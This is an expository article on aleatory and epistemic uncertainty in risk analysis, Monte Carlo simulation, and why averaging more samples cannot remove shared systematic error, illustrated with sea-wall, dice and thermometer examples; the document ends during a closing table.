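# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in risk estimates: why averaging cannot remove systematic error

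## Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of error

A risk estimate is a figure for how likely some harm is and, usually, how bad it would be. Examples are the yearly chance that a bridge fails, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year of running a reactor, and the chance that an earthquake will shake a site harder than some set level. Most such harms are too rare to count directly, so analysts model how the harm could come about and calculate the risk using data on the parts they can measure. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) say that the calculation must include a list of scenarios (what can go wrong), the likelihood of each, and the damage each would do. They disliked the common shorthand of risk as probability times consequence because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score.

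A risk estimate can be wrong because the world is random or because the analyst misunderstands how the world works. Averaging many samples reduces the error from randomness, but it does not correct a misunderstanding that every sample repeats. Explaining why requires two pairs of terms that writers on risk often confuse. Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty describe what someone does not know, while random and systematic error describe how an estimate differs from the true value.

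### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty that a model treats as chance, such as the outcome of the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better evidence or a better model could reduce it. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, illustrates the difference with a safety relief valve, which opens to let excess pressure out of a reactor system. Uncertainty about how many times a valve will operate before it fails is aleatory. Uncertainty about the valve's true failure rate is epistemic, because the rate is a definite number that engineers know only roughly.

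One way to tell aleatory from epistemic uncertainty is to imagine repeating the situation many times. Uncertainty about a quantity is aleatory if the quantity would vary between repetitions, and epistemic if its true value would stay the same but the analyst doesn't know it. This test comes from the US National Academies' report *Risk of Vessel Accidents and Spills in the Aleutian Islands*.

Skipping the test can leave a group of experts answering different questions. *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), guidance that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote for American nuclear regulators and industry, describes such a case. In the 1980s, a study of the Peach Bottom 2 reactor asked experts at what pressure the building around the reactor would burst, and they spread their probabilities over five candidate pressures. Suppose an expert gave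 one of these pressures a probability of 0.3. If the building has a single bursting pressure, the expert is 30 percent confident that this is it. If the bursting pressure varies from one accident to the next, the same 0.3 means that three accidents in ten would burst the building at that pressure. The reviewers interpreted the question differently and debated it at length, until the group judged the variation small and dropped it.

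Most real problems involve both kinds of uncertainty. SSHAC asked its readers to imagine thousands of years of earthquake records from one site. With those records, scientists would know almost exactly how often and how hard the ground there shakes, but they still could not predict next year's strongest shaking.

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example of a similar case. A structure's strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 10, and its load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. Both are normally distributed, and the structure fails when load exceeds strength. The margin between them averages 30, with a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. Failure therefore lies 2.79 standard deviations below the average margin and has a probability of 0.0027. This probability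 reflects only chance variation and assumes that the two averages and two standard deviations are exactly right. If the load really averages 25, the probability of failure is about 0.010, nearly four times as high. An engineer who is unsure of the average load therefore has a range of failure probabilities, one for each value the average might have.

SSHAC conceded that the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is somewhat arbitrary, and some theorists hold that all uncertainty is ultimately lack of knowledge. For any particular model, though, an analyst can separate what the model treats as random from what its builder does not know.

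### Where the terms come from

The philosopher Ian Hacking brought the double meaning of probability to wide attention in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975). He called probability "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces, because the word covers both a degree of belief and the frequency of chance events. In *Duality* (2006), a chapter of the book's second edition, Hacking dated the birth of probability to the decade around 1660, when Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook, Blaise Pascal applied the new reasoning to a wager on God's existence, and John Graunt drew statistical conclusions from London's death records. Hacking thought one notion of evidence was new in 1660, but Daston (2007), in *The History of Emergences*, a review of that edition, reports that Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found it in ancient works on rhetoric and divination. A forecast of a 70 percent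 chance of rain can mean that the forecasters are 70 percent sure, or that it rained on 70 percent of similar days in the past. *Two faces of probability*, on the University of Cambridge website Understanding Uncertainty, gives another example, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you are told that a coin is biased, but not which way, your degree of belief in heads should be one half, although the frequency of heads could be almost anything except one half.

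Engineers ran into the same ambiguity when they began to calculate the risks of nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with it by using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They wrote of the two rival schools of statistics that "both schools are right; they are just talking about two different ideas." An analyst could then say, "I am 90 percent confident that accidents of this size happen no more than once in ten thousand years", which is a probability about a frequency. Their paper does not use the words aleatory and epistemic. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, developed the approach in a 1990 article in *Science*, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) still credits that article for the distinction. SSHAC, whose members included Apostolakis, chose the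 terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" in 1997 because the alternatives, such as plain "uncertainty", had several meanings, and remarked that the concepts were new to most practitioners.

### Random and systematic error

Uncertainty is a state of the person making the estimate, while error is the gap between the estimate and the truth, whether or not anyone suspects it. Random error is the part of the gap that varies from sample to sample and tends to cancel in an average. Systematic error, or bias, is the part that all the samples share, so averaging does not remove it.

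*Uncertainty*, David Brayshaw's article for a University of Reading course on climate information, illustrates both with dice. The faces of a fair die average 3.5. Someone who does not know this can estimate it by rolling the die many times and averaging the results. A single roll can miss 3.5 by as much as 2.5, but high and low rolls offset one another, so the average approaches 3.5. Now suppose the person has only a model of the die and wrongly believes the die has five faces, numbered 1 to 5. Rolls of the model die average 3. The table splits each possible error into its two parts.

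| Roll of the model die | Miss (roll minus 3.5) | Random part (roll minus 3) | Systematic part (3 minus 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +1.5 | +2 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Averaging shrinks the random error toward zero but leaves the systematic error unchanged. Ten thousand rolls of the model die will almost certainly average within a few hundredths of 3, and so will ten thousand more. The agreement between the two batches is not evidence about the real die.

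Epistemic uncertainty and systematic error are different things, although in this example ignorance of the die produced the systematic error. The National Academies treat them as one in their report on nuclear war when they write of "systematic uncertainty due to lack of knowledge". An analyst who is unsure whether the die has five faces or six, and settles on six, has epistemic uncertainty but no bias. If the analyst instead feels sure that it has five, they report no uncertainty about the faces and are wrong by half a point. The overconfident analyst is worse off because they have no reason to check.

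Whether an error is random or systematic also depends on which samples one averages. The NRC's slides list 3 failures in 713 trials for explosive valves, which an explosive charge opens in an emergency, for a failure probability of about 0.42 percent. Another 713 trials might have produced one failure or six, so the error in this estimate is random across repeated rounds of testing. But if an analyst uses 0.42 percent in a computer model that simulates the plant a million times, every run contains the same slightly wrong number, so the error is systematic across those runs.

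Systematic error and epistemic uncertainty overlap when an analyst knows that a model is off but not by how much. SSHAC writes this as *y* = *D* × *y*ₒ, where *y*ₒ is the model's prediction, *y* is the true value, and *D* is a fixed correction factor. The error is systematic because *D* is the same every time, and the uncertainty about *D* is epistemic because nobody yet knows its value. Analysts can estimate *D* by comparing predictions with measurements, but not by repeating the calculation. The NRC's slides give the example of a formula for how fast fire spreads along electrical cables. Comparison with experiments produced a factor with a median of about 15, meaning that real fires typically spread about 15 times as fast as the formula predicted.

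### Observations and runs

An observation is a sample from the world, while a run is a sample from a model, such as one roll of the model die or one simulated year of a power plant. An analyst can average the numbers from either, and they look alike in a spreadsheet.

More observations can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The NRC's slides list 3 failures in 713 trials of explosive valves and 214 failures in 75,452 trials of emergency diesel generators. The 95 percent interval for the valves' failure probability runs from about 0.1 to 1.2 percent, a twelvefold range, while the interval for the generators runs only from 0.25 to 0.32 percent.

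Kaplan and Garrick described how to combine such records with what engineers already know, using the example of how often a particular plant's turbine shuts itself down, or "trips". The analyst starts with a spread of credible rates, based on the turbine's design and on experience at similar plants. The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, to give more weight to rates that fit the plant's own record. As the record grows, the spread narrows around the true rate.

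Simulation runs cannot replace that record. A simulation that assumes two trips a year will average two trips a year over enough simulated years. An analyst who treated those simulated trips as evidence would become more and more certain of their own assumption.

The same contrast holds for the die. Twenty rolls of the real die have a 97 percent chance of including at least one six, which is enough to refute the model with no six. A million rolls of the model would never produce one. Brayshaw also mentions a subtler error, a model die that has all six faces but lands on 1 to 3 too often. No single roll of the real die contradicts this model, and only comparing a long series of real rolls with the model's would reveal the difference.

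Observations also have limits, especially for the rarest harms. Combining the records of many plants makes the estimate more precise for plants in general but, as the NRC's slides warn, not necessarily for the plant under study. Some scenarios have never happened anywhere, and the analyst may not have thought of them, like the person whose model die lacks a six. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, worried less about the accidents it listed than about those it left out.

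Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" to the list and estimating its frequency as they would for any other category, using the fact that nothing in it had yet occurred. Five hundred years of reactor operation without such an accident make a rate above about one in 170 years implausible, but they hardly help distinguish a rate of one in a thousand years from one in a million years.

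## How Monte Carlo simulation averages out randomness

Rolling the model die ten thousand times and averaging the results is a small Monte Carlo simulation. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam and his colleagues developed the method in the 1940s for problems in physics, and its name comes from the casino in Monaco. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) defines simulation as "approximating the output of a model" by repeatedly applying the model's algorithm to random inputs.

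### The algorithm

Suppose engineers want the chance that the sea overtops a 4-metre wall in a given year. They can estimate it in five steps.

1. **Choose a model.** This one describes only the year's highest water level. The level is always at least 2 metres, and each further metre is ten times rarer. The sea therefore passes 3 metres in one year in ten and 4 metres in one year in a hundred.
2. **Draw the inputs.** The computer picks a random number *U* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and turns it into a water level of 2 − log₁₀ *U* metres. A draw of 0.5 gives 2.3 metres, and a draw of 0.004 gives 4.4 metres.
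3. **Compute the outcome.** The computer records 1 if the level exceeds 4 metres and 0 if it does not.
4. **Repeat.** Each simulated year gets a fresh random number, independent of the earlier ones.
5. **Average.** The average of the ones and zeros is the fraction of simulated years in which the sea overtops the wall.

A simulation is unnecessary for this wall because the first step already contains the answer, 1 percent a year. Knowing the answer makes it easy to see how far a simulated estimate is from it.

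Realistic models make the second and third steps harder. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) consider structures such as a tall building in an earthquake. Each run draws a full history of ground shaking, calculates the building's response moment by moment, and records whether the response ever passes a safe limit. *Generation of a global synthetic tropical cyclone hazard dataset using STORM* describes a program that uses 38 years of cyclone records to simulate 10,000 years of cyclones, which analysts can use to estimate the hazard to a particular coast.

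### The law of large numbers and the standard error

Averaging works because of the law of large numbers. If the runs are independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean, their average converges to that mean as the number of runs grows. For the wall, the average converges to 1 percent.

The standard error measures how far the average of a finite number of runs is likely to fall from the model's expected value. If a single run has standard deviation σ, the sum of *N* independent runs has variance *N*σ², because the variances of independent runs add. Dividing the sum by *N* to get the average divides the variance by *N*², which leaves σ²/*N*. The standard error is the square root of this, σ/√*N*. One roll of the five-faced model die has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the average of ten thousand rolls has a standard error of 0.014 and almost certainly falls within a few hundredths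 of the expected value, 3.

When the outcome is yes or no, σ depends only on the probability *p* of a yes. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the mean is *p*, so a yes lies 1 − *p* from the mean and a no lies *p* from it. The average squared distance, σ², is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). The standard error of an estimated probability is therefore √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

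For the wall and 10,000 simulated years, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent runs follow a bell curve, so about 95 percent of such simulations land within 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.2 percentage points, of the model's exact probability.

| Simulated years | Expected overtoppings | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval (percentage points) |
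|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.31 | ±0.62 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.031 | ±0.062 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.010 | ±0.020 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many runs, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

The formula does not contain the number of inputs, so a Monte Carlo simulation with 100 inputs needs no more runs than one with a single input, as long as *p* is the same. By contrast, trying ten values of each of 100 inputs in every combination would take 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. Beck and Zuev add that the shape of the failure region does not matter either.

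In practice the analyst does not know *p* and uses the estimate instead. This works well when the simulation has produced plenty of overtoppings, but a simulation with none gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly mean that the estimate has no sampling error. Beck and Zuev describe a Bayesian calculation that avoids this problem. An analyst who initially treats every value of *p* as equally plausible and then sees no overtopping in 10,000 runs should be 95 percent sure that the model's *p* is below about 0.03 percent.

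### Why rare events are costly

A standard error of 0.1 percentage points is tolerable when *p* is 1 percent but useless when *p* is one in 100,000. For rare events, analysts therefore divide the standard error by *p*. The resulting relative error is close to 1/√(*Np*), where *Np* is the expected number of hits (runs in which the event occurs). A relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 hits, however rare the event is, and therefore about 100/*p* runs. For the 4-metre wall, that is 10,000 runs. If engineers raise the wall to 7 metres, the model's probability of overtopping falls to one in 100,000 and the simulation needs 10 million runs, which take 116 days at one second per run.

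With too few runs, the estimate is usually zero. In 10,000 simulated years, there is a 90 percent chance that the 7-metre wall is never overtopped. In the other 10 percent of cases, the estimate is at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but each one is far from the true value. The introductory text *Monte Carlo* gives a more extreme example, in which particles cross a radiation shield 20 times as thick as the average distance a particle travels before a collision. About two particles in a billion get through, so 50,000 runs have roughly one chance in 10,000 of recording even one.

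Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous cases more often than the model would and then correcting for it. If the model gives an input *x* the probability density *f*(*x*), and the analyst draws it from another density *g*(*x*), each hit counts as *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) instead of 1. For the 7-metre wall, the analyst could simulate only years in which the water passes 6 metres. Such years occur once in 10,000 in the model, so each overtopping counts as 1/10,000. The water tops 7 metres in a tenth of these years, which gives the right answer of one in 100,000. A relative error of 10 percent now takes 900 runs instead of 10 million. In the shielding example, importance sampling cut the statistical error by a factor of 4,247. Ordinary simulation would need about 18 million times as many runs to match it.

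Importance sampling depends on knowing which inputs cause failure. Beck and Zuev tested it on a small system of equations driven by random noise, where failure means leaving a set region. The inputs that cause failure form two separate clusters that are roughly mirror images. Beck and Zuev tried three importance samplers and repeated each simulation 100 times.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread of the estimates, relative to their average |
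|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | 0.0034 | 17% |
| Centred on a random failure and its mirror image | 0.0032 | 132% |
| Centred on the likeliest failure found and its mirror image | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| Centred on the likeliest failure found, without the mirror image | 0.0018 | 5.5% |

The last sampler missed one of the two clusters and gave about half the true probability, yet its estimates varied the least, so someone comparing only the spreads would have chosen it. In theory, endless runs would correct the estimate because this sampler can reach the other cluster, but it does so too rarely to matter in practice. Even the good sampler's estimate fell far below the true probability when Beck and Zuev increased the number of inputs from 10 to 100.

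Subset simulation, which Beck and Zuev recommend for such problems, works even if the analyst does not know which conditions cause failure. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. The probability that the sea passes 7 metres is the probability that it passes 3 metres, times the probability that it passes 4 metres in a year when it passes 3, and so on up to 7. Each of the five factors is one in ten, which is easy to estimate. To get enough simulated years above each level, the computer slightly alters those it has already found. The altered years resemble their originals, so each adds less information than an independent run would. By Beck and Zuev's formula, estimating the probability for the 7-metre wall with a relative error of 10 percent would take about 90,000 runs.

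### Errors in the computation itself

More runs do not remove every computational error. Suppose a more detailed model of the wall follows the water through each storm but checks its level only once an hour. If the water tops the wall at twenty past and falls back by the next check, the run records no overtopping. Every run uses the same hourly check, so the estimate is too low however many storms the computer simulates.

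*Solving Elliptic Equations with Brownian Motion* (2020) describes the same error for a particle that wanders at random inside a disk. The particle can leave the disk and return between two steps, so a simulation that checks only at the steps records its exit too late on average. *Discrete-Time Exit Bias for Nonlinear Langevin Equations* (2026) gives a formula for the delay. If *h* is the time between checks, the average recorded exit time is close to *h*/4 plus the average true exit time for a slightly wider space, with the extra width proportional to √*h*.

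For example, a particle starts midway between two walls, each one unit away, and wanders randomly, taking one unit of time on average to reach a wall. A simulation that checks its position only every 0.01 time units records the arrival late, as if each wall were about 0.058 units farther away, so the average recorded time is about 1.12. A hundred million runs would give a 95 percent interval of about ±0.0002, but it would be centered near 1.12, about 12 percent above the true average.

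Here the analyst knows the cause and can remove it. Checking every 0.0001 units, a step a hundred times finer, brings the average down to about 1.012 but reduces the error only tenfold. Moving each simulated wall inward by the 0.058 units takes less computation and brings the average to about 1.0025, and subtracting *h*/4 then removes nearly all the remaining error. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* describes a third remedy, which is to calculate the probability that the path crossed the barrier between two checks and include it in the estimate. An analyst who does not know the right answer can still detect this kind of error by repeating the simulation with a finer step and checking whether the average changes.

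### Dividing the effort between runs and steps

A fixed amount of computing can buy more runs or finer steps. To choose between them, analysts split the mean square error, which is the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the right answer:

mean square error = variance + bias²

The variance is the squared standard error, and the bias is the gap between the right answer and the value that endless runs would reach. The formula holds because the estimate's error is its random deviation plus the bias. Squaring that sum also produces a term containing the product of the two, which averages to zero because the random deviation does.

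For the particle between two walls, each row of this table takes about ten billion steps of computing. The total error is the square root of the mean square error.

| Time between checks | Runs | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 0.122 | 0.0001 | 0.122 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0117 | 0.0008 | 0.0117 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0045 |
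| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0082 | 0.0083 |

In the first row, nearly all the computation goes to averaging out random error that was already negligible. The third row does best because its bias and standard error are of similar size. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (Giles, 2013) balances the two by keeping the variance and the squared bias each below ε²/2, which ensures that the mean square error stays below a target of ε².

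Greater accuracy still takes much more computation under this rule. In many problems the bias shrinks in proportion to the step size, which is faster than in the particle example. Even then, as *A weighted multilevel Monte Carlo method* (2024) explains, ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many runs with ten times as many steps in each, so the total computation grows a thousandfold.

Giles, a mathematician at Oxford, devised multilevel Monte Carlo to reduce this computing time. The method estimates the average mostly from quick runs with coarse steps and corrects it with a few slower runs with fine steps. If *P*₀ is the result of a coarse run and *P*₁ the result of a fine run, the average of *P*₁ equals the average of *P*₀ plus the average of the difference *P*₁ − *P*₀. To estimate the average difference, the computer pairs each fine run with a coarse run that uses the same random draws.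 The two results are close, so the difference varies little and a few pairs are enough.

Suppose a coarse run takes 1 unit of computing and a fine run takes 100, the results of either have a variance of 1, and the difference between paired coarse and fine runs has a variance of 0.01. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 with fine runs alone would take 10,000 runs, or 1,000,000 units. Combining 20,000 coarse runs with 200 pairs gives the same standard error and uses about 40,000 units. The full method, multilevel Monte Carlo, uses a series of step sizes. Higham (2015), in *An Introduction to Multilevel Monte Carlo for Option Valuation*, estimates that it can run 100 times faster than ordinary Monte Carlo for two digits of accuracy.

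Multilevel Monte Carlo saves less computation for yes-or-no outcomes such as overtopping. If the water comes close to the top of the wall, the coarse run may stay below it while the fine run goes over, so their results differ by 1. Giles describes the same difficulty with financial contracts that pay out only if a price crosses a set level. The method also keeps any bias from the finest steps, because its corrections lead only to the average that the finest simulation would give.

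### What the interval measures

A million simulated years put the 4-metre wall's yearly chance of overtopping at 1 percent, give or take 0.02 percentage points. That interval measures how far the average is likely to be from the model's exact result, assuming the steps are fine enough. The standard error depends only on the spread of the runs and their number, so the interval would be just as narrow if the model were wrong about the sea. To make the result reflect doubts about the model, analysts have to include them in the calculation, for example by nested simulation, which uses one loop for what is unknown and another for what is random.

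In its guidance, the EPA asks analysts to report whether the middle and the tail of their results are numerically stable, which depends on the number of runs. It also accepts Monte Carlo analysis only "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", which more runs cannot provide. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns that standard data analysis tends to understate uncertainty from lack of knowledge because it considers only the random error within a data set.

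In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) considers how often the product of two quantities, *A* and *B*, exceeds 14 when the analyst knows the exact distribution of each. Simulating the two as independent gives 6.5 percent, and a million runs would narrow the 95 percent interval to about ±0.05 percentage points. But the problem does not specify whether *A* and *B* are independent. If large values of one tend to occur with large values of the other, the product exceeds 14 more often, and if they tend to occur with small values, less often. Ferson calculated that the true figure could be anywhere between zero and 25 percent. Ferson also warned that when analysts know how strongly two quantities are correlated, the real risk can still be higher than the simulated one "even with infinitely many replications".

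## Why more samples leave a shared error in place

Ferson's warning applies to any samples, whether they come from a model or from the world, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### The error that averaging cannot reach

Write each sample as the true value plus two errors:

sample = truth + *b* + *e*

The shared error *b* is the same in every sample, while the random error *e* varies around zero with standard deviation σ. As with the five-faced die, only the random errors cancel, so the average of *n* independent samples approaches the truth plus *b* as *n* grows.

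As in the choice between more runs and finer steps, the mean square error is the variance plus the squared bias. Here the bias is *b* and the variance of the average is σ²/*n*, so

mean square error = *b*² + σ²/*n*

Finer steps could shrink the bias of a simulation, but more samples shrink only the second term.

In the table, *b* = 2 and σ = 3. The root mean square error is the square root of the formula. The intervals assume normally distributed random errors.

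| Samples | Root mean square error | 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | ±5.88 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.21 | ±1.86 | 44% |
| 100 | 2.02 | ±0.59 | about one in a million |
| 1,000 | 2.002 | ±0.19 | practically zero |

Averaging ten samples makes the typical error nearly two-fifths smaller than it is with one sample. Going from a hundred samples to a million reduces the remaining error by about 1 percent, and no number of samples brings the typical error below 2.

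The interval's width does not depend on *b*. If *b* were 200 instead of 2, every sample would shift by the same amount and the interval would be just as wide.

### The sea wall with a wrong model

Suppose the sea overtops the 4-metre wall in 3 percent of years, but the model's rate is still 1 percent, a shared error of −2 percentage points. With 100 simulated years, the 95 percent interval around the model's rate extends up to 2.95 percent, just short of the true rate. With a million, it extends only to 1.02 percent. The true rate is 2 standard errors from the model's rate in the smaller simulation and 200 in the larger. An engineer who mistook these for intervals around the real wall's overtopping rate would become more confident in the wrong answer with each batch of runs.

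The effective sample size is the number of independent, unbiased samples that would be as accurate as the samples in hand. For the wall, an unbiased sample is one real year. A real year's result, overtopped or not, has a variance of 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291. Averaging 73 such years gives a standard error of 2 percentage points, the same as the error of the simulation. If the years are independent, a million simulated years therefore estimate the real risk about as well as 73 years of records at the wall. Similarly, Harvard (2021) reported that a vaccination survey of 250,000 people had an effective sample size below 10.

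### When nobody knows the size of the shared error

An analyst who knew *b* would subtract it. More often the analyst knows only that a shared error is likely, roughly how large it might be, and that it could go in either direction. Statisticians express this by treating *b* as a random draw, made once for the whole study, with mean zero and variance τ². Each sample then has variance *s*² = τ² + σ². Two samples from the same study have separate random errors but the same *b*, so their covariance is τ² and their correlation is ρ = τ²/*s*².

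The variance of the average follows by counting terms. The variance of the sum of *n* samples contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ*s*². Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = *s*²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the same proof for experiments in which one user supplies several measurements. As *n* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero, but the first remains.

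The average of *n* independent samples with the same variance *s*² would have variance *s*²/*n*. Comparing the two expressions shows that the average of *n* correlated samples is only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. This effective sample size rises with *n* but never passes 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, credit the formula to the survey statisticians Kish and Cochran and explain it with members of one household, who tend to answer alike. They study repeated answers from one language model, but the arithmetic is the same. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is ten independent samples. The tenth sample then adds about a quarter of an independent one, and the hundredth adds less than a hundredth.

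With τ = 2 and σ = 3, *s*² is 13, ρ is 4/13, or about 0.31, and the limit is 3.25. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* (2026) rearranges the formula to show that an analyst needs *m*(1 − ρ)/(1 − *m*ρ) correlated samples to match *m* independent ones. Matching two takes four samples, after rounding up, while matching three takes 27, matching 3.2 takes 144, and matching 3.25 would take infinitely many.

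The earlier formula, *b*² + σ²/*n*, gives the mean square error of a study whose shared error is *b*. The new formula averages that over every *b* the study could have drawn. Since *s*²ρ is τ² and *s*²(1 − ρ) is σ², the variance of the average is τ² + σ²/*n*, where τ² is the average of *b*². With τ = 2, the typical errors are again 3.6, 2.2 and 2.02.

The limit on the effective sample size depends on the kind of sample used for comparison. Samples without the error *b* have a variance of 9, so 9/4, or 2.25, of them would match an endless supply of samples that share one draw of *b*. The limit of 3.25 instead uses samples that each have a fresh draw of *b*. Those have a variance of 13, so it takes 13/4 of them.

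Because *b* averages zero across many studies, a statistician may correctly call the sample average "unbiased", but the average from a single study still includes that study's *b*. Suppose a factory makes thermometers whose calibration errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and single readings scatter by another 3 degrees. A laboratory that buys one thermometer and takes 100 readings repeats the same calibration error in every reading. A 95 percent interval based only on the scatter of the readings would be ±0.6 degrees. If calibration errors follow a bell curve, only 23 percent of such laboratories would have the true temperature inside their interval, and with 1,000 readings each, only 7 percent would. An interval that allowed for the calibration error would be about ±4 degrees in both cases.

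Some correlated samples converge on the right answer. Bay and Yearick point out that the formula still holds when some pairs of samples are more alike than others, as long as ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Averaging has a limit only if that average correlation stays above zero as samples accumulate. The altered years of subset simulation have no such limit, because their resemblance to the original year fades over many alterations. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.5, samples two apart 0.25, and so on, then *n* samples are worth about *n*/3 independent ones. The analyst needs three times as many runs but can still get as close to the model's answer as they like. A shared error, by contrast, correlates the first sample with the millionth as strongly as with the second, so the average correlation stays above zero however many samples are added.

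### Observations and a wrong model

Observations, unlike model runs, can correct an analyst's beliefs, but they lead to the truth only if the model can represent it. Bayes' theorem assigns probability only to the hypotheses the model allows, so if all of them are wrong, the analyst will end up believing a wrong one.

Belief gathers on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average, over real observations, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the candidate's. Each new observation multiplies a candidate's weight by the observation's probability under that candidate. Over a long record, the candidate with the highest average log-probability, which is also the one with the smallest divergence, outgrows the rest exponentially. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, credit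 this result to Robert Berk's work of 1966 and 1970, and add that for smooth models belief eventually forms a bell curve around this candidate that narrows as data accumulate.

Suppose the sea wall engineers keep the shape of their model, in which each further metre of water is a fixed number of times rarer, but learn that number from records instead of assuming ten. In reality, the factor is ten in nine years out of ten, but in the other years a different kind of storm makes each further metre only 2.2 times rarer. Overall, the sea passes 4 metres in 3 percent of years. No single factor describes both kinds of year. For this family of models, the divergence is smallest when the model's average height above 2 metres equals the real average, 0.52 metres, which corresponds to a factor of 6.9.

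| Yearly chance that the sea passes | Truth | Least bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 7 metres | 1 in 510 | 1 in 16,000 |

After 100 years of typical records, the engineers' 95 percent interval for the chance of passing 4 metres would run from about 0.8 to 4 percent and include the true value. After 10,000 years it would run from about 1.9 to 2.3 percent and exclude it. The error is far larger at 7 metres, where the least bad model is wrong by a factor of 30. Ordinary years dominate the record and determine the fit, but nearly all the danger comes from the other storms.

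The interval's stated probability may be wrong even for the least bad value. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a model that correctly uses a normal distribution with an unknown mean but wrongly fixes its variance at 1. Belief settles on the true mean, but if the real standard deviation is 3, the 95 percent interval is a third of the proper width and contains the mean only 49 percent of the time. If the real standard deviation is well below 1, the interval is needlessly wide. In the sea wall example, water levels vary more than the fitted model allows, and the 95 percent interval would contain the least bad value about 89 percent of the time.

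Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that belief may also never converge when several candidates are equally close to the truth. Suppose an analyst tosses a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that the chance of heads is one quarter or three quarters. Every head triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and every tail cuts them to a third. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 80, which gives odds of roughly 10³⁸ to 1 for one of the two wrong answers. If the analyst keeps tossing, the other side will eventually take the lead, and the analyst will become nearly certain of the other wrong answer. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews simulations of another failure, in which belief settled on a blend of candidates that was closer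 to the truth than any single one.

A wrong model can also make epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric. If an analyst estimates noise from the scatter of the data around a fitted curve, the estimate includes the curve's error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, found this with a group of neural networks trained on artificial data. In a region where the data had almost no noise, the networks all missed the true curve in much the same way. Because their predictions were similar, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low, and their shared error inflated the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

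### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, illustrate the problem with a simple machine that turns effort *x* into work *y*. The engineer assumes that *y* = β*x* and wants to learn the machine's efficiency, β, from experiments. Friction takes a growing share as the effort rises, so the real output is 0.65*x*/(1 + 0.05*x*). At very low effort, friction hardly matters and the efficiency is 0.65, which is the value the engineer wants to find. At an effort of 4, the machine loses 17 percent of its ideal output.

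In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk about this work, O'Hagan (2015) gave the estimates of β from experiments over three ranges of effort. The standard deviation calculated for each estimate in the analysis is in parentheses.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
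| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Endless | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

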